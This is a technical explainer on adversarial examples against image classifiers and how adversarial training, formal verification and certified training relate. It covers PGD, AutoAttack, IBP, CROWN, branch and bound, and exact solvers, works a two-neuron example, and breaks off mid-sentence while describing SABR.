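# Adversarial training and formal verification of neural networks: how they are related

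## What robustness training and verification each try to achieve

A tiny, deliberately chosen change to an input can flip a neural network's output. Adversarial training and formal verification both address this weakness. In adversarial training, developers search for damaging changes during training and adjust the network until those changes stop working. In formal verification, a program tries to prove that no change below a stated size can alter a finished network's output. Researchers developed both methods mostly on image classifiers, which take in the pixel values of a picture and return one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the label.

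### Adversarial examples

The standard example, reprinted in surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error of GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into classes. They then moved every value by 0.007 in the direction that would increase the error. This is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the picture looks unchanged to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon.

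Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear score, $w^\top x$, to explain why such a small change has such a large effect. If each of $n$ pixels changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average absolute value $m$, the score increases by $\epsilon m n$. This increase grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 0.1$ the score increases by about 7.8.

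Random noise is far less harmful, because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the two on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Distortions chosen against the network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero. They also coined the term "adversarial example" and showed a set of slightly altered photographs, every one of which AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled "ostrich".

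Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) came to the problem independently, from computer security, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. They got malicious PDF files past malware detectors using what is still, in outline, the standard attack. They altered each file by following the gradient of the detector's score, and pulled it back whenever it went beyond a maximum distance from the original.

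### Norm balls, margins and the robustness property

To say anything exact about "small" changes, one has to fix a measure of size and a limit. Write $x$ for the original input and $x'$ for a changed one. The difference between them is the perturbation, and the limit $\epsilon$ on its size is the perturbation budget. All the inputs within budget form the norm ball around $x$:

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon\}.$$

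The norm $\|\cdot\|$ measures the size of a perturbation. Most work on images uses the max norm, written $\ell_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The "ball" is then a box, since each pixel can change by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others. The Euclidean norm, $\ell_2$, is the usual alternative.

The second ingredient is the margin. If $f_j(x')$ is the network's score for class $j$ and $y$ is the correct class, the margin at $x'$ is

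$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x').$$

A positive margin means a correct answer. The network is robust at $x$ if the margin is positive everywhere in the ball:

$$m(x') > 0 \quad \text{for every } x' \in B_\epsilon(x).$$

The claim is hard to prove because it covers every image in the ball. For an MNIST digit with a max-norm budget of 0.1, each pixel has at least 26 permitted values even if we count only the images that an 8-bit file can store, so one ball contains more than $10^{1100}$ images. Finding a single image with a negative margin refutes the claim, but finding positive margins on a million images does not prove it.

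### The min-max objective and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\delta$ for the perturbation, and $L$ for the loss, a number that rises as the network scores wrong classes higher relative to the correct one. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss at one input, and searching for it means attacking the network. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. If a developer could drive the worst-case loss close to zero at every input, no permitted perturbation could fool the network, so the network would have the robustness property.

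Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, at least not inside a training loop. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which under the max norm works as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the ball around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
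4. Project back into the ball: any pixel that is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value returns to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and keep the final image.

On MNIST, PGD took 40 steps of size 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it took 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The panda attack, known as the fast gradient sign method, uses the same idea but takes only one step, of size $\epsilon$. One step was too weak for training at large budgets, because networks learned to handle the images it produced but had no robustness against PGD.

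In adversarial training, the developer runs PGD against the current weights for each batch of images, computes the gradient of the loss at the perturbed images, and updates the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies treating the worst perturbation as fixed when computing this gradient. Its conditions do not hold here, because PGD finds only approximate maxima and the networks are not smooth. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on their observation that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

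They also had evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum. For several test images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that such attacks miss.

### Measuring robustness with attacks

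The natural score for an adversarially trained network is its empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it classifies correctly under every attack tried. This score depends heavily on which attacks are used. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under the 7-step PGD used in its training, and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

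A network's performance against the attack it was trained on is weak evidence of robustness, because doing well against a familiar attack is easy. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* gives this warning after reporting that adversarial training on MNIST with a budget of 0.1 cuts the error under PGD from 71% to 2.8%. The chapter then tries longer runs and random starts, which barely change the error. That is reassuring, but someone may still invent a better attack.

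*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that published evaluations had often been too weak. Two causes were PGD's fixed step size and the usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network's scores are very large, the probability of the correct class rounds to 1, the gradient rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant does not change the predicted labels, but on one CIFAR-10 defence it was enough to make PGD work again, which showed that the network had looked robust because of the scale of its outputs.

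Their remedy, AutoAttack, is now the standard suite for evaluation. It combines four attacks and leaves the user nothing to tune:

- two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that rescaling cannot affect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and simply queries the network, up to 5,000 times per image.

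Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed it as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defences, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known estimate of its robust accuracy.

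### What a verifier does

A verifier takes a network, an input and a budget, and tries to determine whether the robustness property holds throughout the ball. It returns "proved" if no input in the ball breaks the property, a counterexample if it finds an input that does, or "unknown" if it stopped without an answer because its method was too coarse or its time ran out. PGD can find a counterexample, but it can't prove that none exists.

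A verifier is sound if it never calls a false property true. It is complete if, given enough time, it confirms every true property. Neither is much use alone, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first verifier to handle networks of practical interest. It works on networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Once every ReLU is fixed as "on" or "off", the network is linear and easy to analyse, but 300 ReLUs allow $2^{300}$ combinations. Reluplex instead searches for an input that violates the property being checked while letting some neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule. It repairs these neurons one at a time, and splits into "on" and "off" cases only when repairs to a neuron keep failing. Katz and colleagues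 proved that the procedure is sound and complete, and that the underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case.

They tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that give steering advice to unmanned aircraft. The results included proofs, timeouts and a counterexample. One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when an intruder is distant and much slower (a low score marks the preferred action). Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on 4. For another property, about consistent advice at large vertical separation, it found a counterexample. They also checked robustness around five arbitrary inputs of one network. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at a budget of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. Work on the method continues with *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which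 presents a verification framework for convolutional networks, the usual design for images.

### Certified accuracy and the first certified defences

By 2017, stronger attacks had broken several defences, and exact verification was far too slow to use during training. Two groups released solutions within days of each other. Both replaced the network with a simpler approximation that covered all its possible behaviour, used it to compute a guaranteed upper bound on the loss any perturbation could cause, and trained the network to lower that bound.

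In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) did this for networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.1, they guaranteed that no attack could push the test error above 35%. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) handled deeper, convolutional networks and guaranteed an error below 5.8% at the same budget.

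Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust within the budget. Both conditions are needed because a network can be provably robust on an input it misclassifies. The true robust accuracy on a test set is at least the certified accuracy and at most the empirical accuracy. The tutorial network's 2.8% error under PGD is lower than Wong and Kolter's 5.8% at the same budget of 0.1, but the 2.8% includes only failures that the attack found, while the 5.8% is an upper bound on the failures that can exist.

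### Robust and certifiable are different properties

*Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues, argues that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network trained with aggressive augmentation, meaning on many altered copies of its data, may be very hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, because a simple formula gives the exact distance from any input to the point where the label flips, but it is still easy to fool if those distances are small.

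Goodfellow and colleagues had already produced a classifier of the second sort. Their linear model for telling 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits attacked with a max-norm budget of 0.25. The one-step attack finds the true worst case for a linear model, so the 99% error rate is exact. One could certify the exact robust radius of every input, but almost all of these radii would be too small to be useful.

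Robustness and certifiability are independent as properties of networks, but not as claims about a single input, since a sound proof at budget $\epsilon$ implies robustness at $\epsilon$. The augmented network is a less clear example of this independence than the linear one. If it uses ReLUs, a complete verifier could in principle find its robust distance by repeatedly halving the range of budgets, as Brau and colleagues point out, but computing time is the obstacle. Robustness therefore depends only on the network, while certifiability in practice also depends on the proof method and the available computing time.

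Early experiments support this. An adversarially trained network in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* held up well against PGD, but the proven upper bound on its error was far higher than the error PGD caused. Later the same year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced a tighter proof method and obtained meaningful guarantees for three networks that had been trained without regard to that method.

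## Attacks and proofs as two bounds on the same worst case

Adversarial training and verification both depend on the worst-case loss, which usually takes too long to compute exactly. An attack gives an estimate that is never too high, and a relaxation gives one that is never too low. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, writes this as two inequalities. If $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the input an attack returns and $\overline{L}(x)$ is the loss computed from a relaxation, then

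$$L(x_{\text{adv}}) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(x') \;\le\; \overline{L}(x).$$

The left inequality holds however weak the attack is, because $x_{\text{adv}}$ is a point in the ball, and the maximum over the ball is at least as large as the value at any point in it.

The right-hand inequality holds because a relaxation is a simpler set or function that contains everything the network can do within the budget. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a relaxation may include activations that no real input produces, but must include every activation that a real input can produce. Maximising over this larger set therefore gives a result at least as large as the true worst case.

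The loss falls as the margin rises, so the same statement about margins runs the other way:

$$\underline{m}(x) \;\le\; \min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} m(x') \;\le\; m(x_{\text{adv}}).$$

The network is robust at $x$ if the lower bound $\underline{m}(x)$ is positive, and not robust if $m(x_{\text{adv}})$ is negative. If zero lies between these two values, neither method determines whether the network is robust there.

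To bound the worst-case loss, a verifier finds a lower bound on each margin (the correct class's score minus another class's score), then computes the loss as if all the margins were at those bounds at once. De Palma notes that this works for losses such as cross-entropy, which rise with the wrong classes' scores and don't change when the same amount is added to every score. With more than two classes, the result can exceed the true worst-case loss even if each bound is exact, because the margins may reach their lowest values at different inputs.

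### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLUs, whose margin is

$$m(x_1, x_2) = 3.5 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The original input is $(0,0)$, where the margin is 3.5. Under the max norm, the ball is the square in which both inputs lie between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

An attacker tries to maximize the sum of the two ReLUs. When $x_1 \ge |x_2|$, both are on, $x_2$ cancels, and the sum is $2x_1$. When $x_2 > |x_1|$, only the first is on and the sum is $x_1 + x_2$. When $x_2 < -|x_1|$, only the second is on and the sum is $x_1 - x_2$. When $x_1 \le -|x_2|$, both are off. The sum therefore has a maximum of $2\epsilon$, reached along the right-hand edge of the square, and the true worst margin is $3.5 - 2\epsilon$. The network is robust for every budget below 1.75.

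At $\epsilon = 2$ the network is not robust, since the margin at $(2,0)$ is $-0.5$. PGD finds this counterexample from $(0.5, 0)$, because the gradient points along $x_1$ and each step moves the input to the right. It fails from $(-0.5, 0)$, where both ReLUs receive $-0.5$ and output zero. Small changes to the input leave both outputs at zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. It returns a margin of 3.5, the highest this network can give. This is still a valid upper bound on the true minimum of $-0.5$, but it is too loose to show that the network is not robust.

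The flat region covers a quarter of the square. From anywhere else, enough small steps lead to a counterexample. One random start fails with probability 1/4, so ten independent starts all fail about once in a million tries. For a real image classifier, nobody knows how much of the ball is flat or leads to a point that isn't a counterexample, so the failure probability can't be calculated this way.

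### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP), which De Palma describes as the least expensive verifier of this type, carries one lower and one upper limit for each neuron through the network:

1. Each input lies in $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$.
2. Both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ therefore lie in $[-2\epsilon, 2\epsilon]$.
3. Each ReLU turns negative values into zero, so its output lies in $[0, 2\epsilon]$.
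4. Subtracting the largest possible value of both ReLUs gives a margin of at least $3.5 - 4\epsilon$.

At $\epsilon = 1$ this bound is $-0.5$, so IBP returns "unknown", although the true worst margin is 1.5. The error enters in step 4. The first ReLU reaches 2 only at $(1,1)$ and the second only at $(1,-1)$, so no input makes both equal 2. IBP still allows for that combination because its intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same $x_2$.

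### Linear bounds

CROWN keeps track of that dependence by bounding the margin with a linear function of the inputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe how it treats a ReLU whose input $z$ lies between known limits $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$ the ReLU returns $z$, and if $u \le 0$ it returns zero, so in both cases it is already linear. If zero lies between the limits, the ReLU is "unstable", and CROWN encloses it between two straight lines:

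$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval. With the limits $-2\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$ from IBP, it is $z/2 + \epsilon$. The margin subtracts both ReLUs, so a lower bound on the margin needs the upper lines:

$$m \;\ge\; 3.5 - \Big(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + \epsilon\Big) - \Big(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + \epsilon\Big) = 3.5 - 2\epsilon - x_1 \;\ge\; 3.5 - 3\epsilon.$$

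Here $x_2$ cancels, as it does in the true function when both ReLUs are on. At $\epsilon = 1$ the bound is $+0.5$, which proves robustness where IBP failed.

In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output. At each layer it replaces every unstable ReLU with the upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient, until it has a linear function of the inputs alone. A simple formula then gives the minimum of that function over the norm ball.

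| Result for the two-neuron network | Formula | $\epsilon = 1$ | $\epsilon = 1.5$ | $\epsilon = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack started at $(-0.5, 0)$ | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| True worst margin | $3.5 - 2\epsilon$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Linear bounds (CROWN) | $3.5 - 3\epsilon$ | 0.5 | −1 | −2.5 |
| IBP | $3.5 - 4\epsilon$ | −0.5 | −2.5 | −4.5 |

A better choice of $\alpha$ often tightens the bound on larger networks, and Wang and colleagues describe tuning it by gradient ascent. The choice of $\alpha$ makes no difference here because the calculation doesn't use the lower lines. A linear program that used every line at once would also give $3.5 - 3\epsilon$.

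Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, trace the limit of linear methods to one condition in the exact description of a ReLU. A ReLU with input $z$ outputs $p$, where $z = p - n$, both $p$ and $n$ are at least zero, and $pn = 0$. The last condition means that $p$ or $n$ must be zero, and linear constraints can only approximate it because it involves a product. Semidefinite programs optimise over matrices of such products, so they can represent more of the condition. On 100 ReLU networks, the bound of Zhang and colleagues matched the exact answer in 95% of cases.

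Their method speeds up the calculation with a search that can stop at a local minimum. A local minimum may lie above the true minimum of the relaxation, so it isn't a valid lower bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a separate procedure to certify that the minimum is global. An attack that stops at a local optimum can still return a valid counterexample, but a proof has to rule out any lower value.

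### Branch and bound

At $\epsilon = 1.5$ the two-neuron network is robust, with a true worst margin of 0.5. A good attack finds a margin of 0.5 and the linear bound is $-1$. Zero lies between them, so we can't tell from these bounds alone whether the network is robust. Branch and bound resolves such uncertainty by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. It discards cases with a positive bound and splits the rest until none remain or it finds a counterexample.

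One way to divide the problem is to split the input region. Splitting the square on the sign of $x_2$ gives an upper half in which $x_2$ lies between 0 and $\epsilon$. There $x_1 + x_2$ is still at most $2\epsilon$, but $x_1 - x_2$ is at most $\epsilon$, so IBP gives $3.5 - 3\epsilon$. The lower half gives the same bound by symmetry, so IBP with one split matches the linear bound on the whole square.

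More generally, cutting the square into $k$ equal strips along $x_2$ gives an IBP bound of

$$3.5 - 2\epsilon - \frac{2\epsilon}{k}.$$

Seven strips are enough for a proof at $\epsilon = 1.5$, but 35 are required at $\epsilon = 1.7$, where the true margin is only 0.1. Even for two neurons, the number required grows without limit as $\epsilon$ approaches 1.75.

Cutting up the inputs is impractical when there are thousands of pixels. The alternative is to split on whether an unstable ReLU is on or off. At $\epsilon = 1.5$, with linear bounds, this works as follows:

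- If $x_1 + x_2 < 0$, the first ReLU is zero. The upper line for the second is at most 3, so the margin is at least 0.5 and this case is proved.
- If $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, the first ReLU equals $x_1 + x_2$. With the upper line for the second, the bound is still $-1$, so this case needs another split.
- If the second ReLU is also on, the margin is exactly $3.5 - 2x_1$, which is at least 0.5.
- If the second ReLU is off, the margin is $3.5 - x_1 - x_2$, which is also at least 0.5.

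The three final cases cover the whole square, so the proof is complete. Plain interval arithmetic would not have completed the proof with these splits because, with both ReLUs on, it would still bound $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ separately, without accounting for the cancellation.

In larger networks, the condition that defines a case, such as $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, can tighten the bound. A linear-programming solver can include these conditions but is slow, while CROWN leaves them out and can therefore keep working on a case that no input satisfies. Wang and colleagues solved this by adding a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ for each condition. Every non-negative value of $\beta$ gives a valid bound, so the program can improve the bound by gradient ascent and stop at any time. Their verifier was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming. If the verifier runs out of time,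 the lowest bound among the remaining cases is still valid for the whole ball.

Running time also depends on which neuron is split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) proposes looking at the input where the linear bound is lowest. For the example at $\epsilon = 1.5$, one such input is $(1.5, 1.5)$. The bound there is $-1$ but the network's margin is 0.5, so this is a spurious counterexample, one that exists only in the relaxation. The whole error comes from the second ReLU, where the relaxation is loose and its line gives 1.5 instead of 0. The line for the first ReLU gives the correct value of 3.

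### Exact solvers

Branch and bound is complete if it can split every unstable ReLU and its bounds are exact once no unstable ReLU remains. Two older families of exact methods use general-purpose solving techniques.

Satisfiability solvers search for an input that breaks the property, which here means an input with a margin of zero or less. The two-neuron network has four cases, one for each on-off combination of its ReLUs. With both on, a margin of zero or less requires $x_1 \ge 1.75$. With only one on, it requires $x_1 + x_2 \ge 3.5$ or $x_1 - x_2 \ge 3.5$, depending on which one. With both off, the margin is always 3.5, so no input breaks the property. At $\epsilon = 1.5$ all four cases are impossible, which proves robustness. At $\epsilon = 2$ the both-on case has solutions, including $(2,0)$. Reluplex is a solver of this kind, though it avoids most of these case splits.

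Mixed-integer solvers handle linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give the usual encoding of a ReLU with input $z$ and output $y$:

$$y - s = z, \quad y \ge 0, \quad s \ge 0, \quad y \le M^+(1 - d), \quad s \le M^- d, \quad d \in \{0, 1\}.$$

When $d = 0$, $s$ must be zero and the ReLU outputs $z$. When $d = 1$, the output $y$ must be zero. The constants $M^+$ and $M^-$ must be large enough to cover every value $z$ can take, and IBP can supply them. If IBP shows that $z$ never changes sign, the solver needs no switch $d$ for that neuron. Many exact verifiers therefore begin with a relaxation that is fast to compute.

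The encoding also connects exact methods to linear bounds. If $d$ may be a fraction, the constraints on $y$ reduce to the upper line that CROWN uses. At $(1.5, 0)$ in the example, setting $d = 1/4$ lets the first ReLU return 2.25 for an input of 1.5. The solver starts from this relaxed problem, gets a lower bound of $-1$, and raises it by forcing the switches to 0 or 1.

### Why exact verification is NP-complete

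A problem is NP-complete if a short hint makes a "yes" answer quick to check, and if every other problem with this property can be translated into it. Deciding whether any allowed input to a ReLU network leads to a specified output, such as a wrong label, is NP-complete.

The hint can be a list saying which ReLUs are on. Given the list, the network is linear, so a linear program takes polynomial time to find a suitable input or show that there is none. The original argument by Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the hint. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that this argument didn't rule out an input with an enormous number of digits, and their own proof closes that gap.

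The other half of the proof shows that neural networks can encode logic puzzles. The standard one, 3SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three statements to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause:

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3).$$

This is 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. A negated statement is $1 - x$. Adding up $n$ clauses gives $n$ only if all of them hold. To force each input to be exactly 0 or 1, the network uses two ReLUs to compute $|x - \tfrac12|$, which on the interval from 0 to 1 equals $\tfrac12$ only at the ends. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such a network reaches the required output would therefore solve 3SAT quickly. Sälzer and Lange also repaired a flaw in how the earlier proof forced the inputs to be 0 or 1.

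They then showed that the problem stays NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, and even when the weights and biases take only one negative value, zero and one positive value. However, exact verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that a relaxation needs a fixed number of passes through the network, while a complete verifier with $s$ neurons to split may have to check $2^s$ cases.

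NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real instances are much easier. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report a test on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines the linear bounds and branch and bound described above, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 inputs. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, or about 5%. On the network with the most timeouts, the share was 14.33%.

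### Complete but unsound, sound but incomplete

An attack can serve as a verifier if it answers "robust" whenever it finds no counterexample. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that this verifier is complete. If the network is robust, there is no counterexample to find, so the attack answers "robust". (The attack has to run on the deployed network, since rounding errors can make the network behave differently from its mathematical description.) The verifier is not sound, however, because an attack can miss a counterexample. At $\epsilon = 2$, the attack that starts at $(-0.5, 0)$ would wrongly declare the two-neuron network robust.

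A relaxation never certifies a network that isn't robust, but it can fail to certify a robust one, as IBP does here at $\epsilon = 1$.

*Counterexample Guided Branching* calls attacks "incomplete" in a different sense, so it doesn't contradict this. It means that an attack, as a search for counterexamples, may miss some. If the attack has to give a verdict, each miss becomes a false "robust".

SobolBox, a program in the 2026 competition, gives verdicts of this sort. It samples a network's inputs, uses optimisation to look for extreme outputs, and reports a property as true if the range it has found contains no violation. That range can be too narrow, because the search may have missed the real extremes. SobolBox gave 204 of these answers, which its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound".

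The same two errors affect scores on whole test sets. In an MNIST example from *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki et al., 2026), attacks show that at most 48% of inputs can be robust. A linear relaxation certified 14% and a semidefinite one 22%. Both methods are sound, so an input counts as certified if either succeeds. Running the faster linear method first, and the semidefinite one only on the inputs still uncertified, certified 36% and took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the semidefinite method alone. The combination did so much better partly because the semidefinite solver often failed to converge. The remaining 12%, which were neither certified nor successfully attacked, could be robust inputs that both relaxations missed or vulnerable ones that the attacks missed.

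### Attacks as the first step of verification

Verifiers usually start with an attack because it takes little compute and finding a counterexample makes a proof attempt pointless. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, runs PGD, then CROWN, then CROWN with tuned slopes, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, tests a fixed number of sampled inputs, then tries increasingly precise relaxations and finally, where possible, an exact analysis.

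In the competition, basic methods found nearly as many counterexamples, the failures an attack looks for, as the best verifier did, but far fewer proofs that none existed. On the 3,373 problems of the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. SuperSimple, which uses basic methods, found 1,007 counterexamples (85% as many) but only 544 proofs (27% as many). It ran without a graphics processor, which may explain part of the difference.

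The scoring rules reflect the different kinds of evidence. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network. Proofs have no equally simple check. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10, so guessing "robust" after a failed attack raises the expected score only if such guesses are right more than about 94% of the time.

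### Measuring attacks with exact solvers

If a network is small enough, an exact solver can show how far an attack is from the true worst case. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* by searching for the smallest perturbation that changes an input's label to a chosen target.

They began with a counterexample from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradients to look for a small perturbation that produces the target label. The size of that perturbation is an upper limit on the smallest one that works, and zero is a lower limit. They then used Reluplex to check for counterexamples with perturbations no larger than the midpoint of the two limits. Finding a counterexample lowers the upper limit, and proving that none exists raises the lower limit. They repeated this until the limits were within 0.001 of each other. On the two-neuron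 network, the same procedure would converge to 1.75.

Their MNIST classifier had three layers of 24 neurons and an accuracy of 97%. They took ten images of digits and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 90 cases. Under the max norm, Reluplex finished 38 of them. In those cases the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 and the smallest possible perturbations averaged 0.038, which were smaller by 11.6% on average. The finished cases were probably not typical, since the attack's average over all 90 was 0.063.

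Carlini and colleagues took the result as support for the conjecture by Mądry and colleagues that no gradient attack would do much better than PGD. But the result is based on averages, and in many cases the smallest perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. Starting with a small step towards the true optimum fixed this, but starting with random steps did not help much. This weakens the evidence from the 100,000 restarts that Mądry and colleagues ran, because random starts that reach similar losses may all have missed the same better solution.

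Carlini and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained copy of the classifier. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished on both networks, the average smallest perturbation rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. These are proven minimum distances, so the average improvement holds against every possible attack on those inputs. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, adversarial training shrank the smallest perturbation, by 12.8% on average.

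The attack missed the optimum by about the same percentage on both networks, so adversarial training had not just made counterexamples harder for this attack to find. It had also made the network easier to verify. Under the max norm, Reluplex finished 81 of the 90 cases on the adversarially trained network and 38 on the original. Carlini and colleagues suspected this was because fewer ReLUs were switching between on and off, but they counted the switches and found no significant difference.

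## Training losses that combine attacks with proven bounds

Adversarial training made the small MNIST classifier of Carlini and colleagues easier to verify, but only as a side effect. In certified training, developers aim for provability directly by training the network to improve a bound computed from a relaxation. The first losses for certified training used only the bound, but the losses that now give the best results on ReLU networks combine it with an attack.

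### Training on the bound alone

Wong and Kolter's 2018 loss is the upper bound $\overline{L}(x)$ on the worst-case loss, computed from a linear relaxation. IBP losses, which appeared in the same year, compute the bound from intervals instead. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) puts the computation for an IBP training step at about twice that of an ordinary step, because each layer has to compute both lower and upper limits. Adversarial training with a 10-step attack takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, so training on a proven bound can take less computation than training on an attack.

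The intervals are very wide early in training, so developers raise the budget gradually from zero to its target. CROWN-IBP (2020) was meant to give tighter bounds with a moderate amount of computation, using IBP for the bounds inside the network and CROWN's linear bounds only for the final scores. Its training schedule could still shift back from these tighter bounds to plain IBP. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) report in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* that better starting weights and batch normalisation, which rescales activations within each batch, made such schedules unnecessary in 2021.

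Pure bound losses greatly reduce ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, a carefully tuned IBP network in *CTBENCH* classified 67.5% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 56.0%. The same architecture reached 91.3% on unaltered images with ordinary training and 88.7% with adversarial training. A bound loss can penalize a network that is already robust. The two-neuron network is robust at $\epsilon = 1$, but its IBP margin is negative, so IBP training would keep changing its weights.

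### Mixing the attack with the bound

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues looked for losses that cover the whole range between the adversarial loss and the bound loss. They call a family of losses expressive if a single mixing weight $a$ controls it in the following way:

- at $a = 0$ it equals the adversarial loss $L(x_{\text{adv}})$;
- at $a = 1$ it equals the bound loss $\overline{L}(x)$;
- as $a$ goes from 0 to 1 it rises continuously and stays between those two values.

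Their simplest example, CC-IBP, mixes the margins and then computes the loss. If $\ell$ is the function that turns margins into a loss,

$$L_a^{\text{CC}} = \ell\big((1-a)\,m(x_{\text{adv}}) + a\,\underline{m}(x)\big).$$

With more than two classes, CC-IBP does this for every score difference separately. MTL-IBP computes the two losses first and mixes those:

$$L_a^{\text{MTL}} = (1-a)\,L(x_{\text{adv}}) + a\,\overline{L}(x).$$

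SABR, an earlier method that also meets the definition, computes the IBP loss over a smaller ball that contains the attacked input. The small ball has radius $a\epsilon$, and its centre is the attacked input, moved towards $x$ just far enough for the small ball to fit inside the original one:

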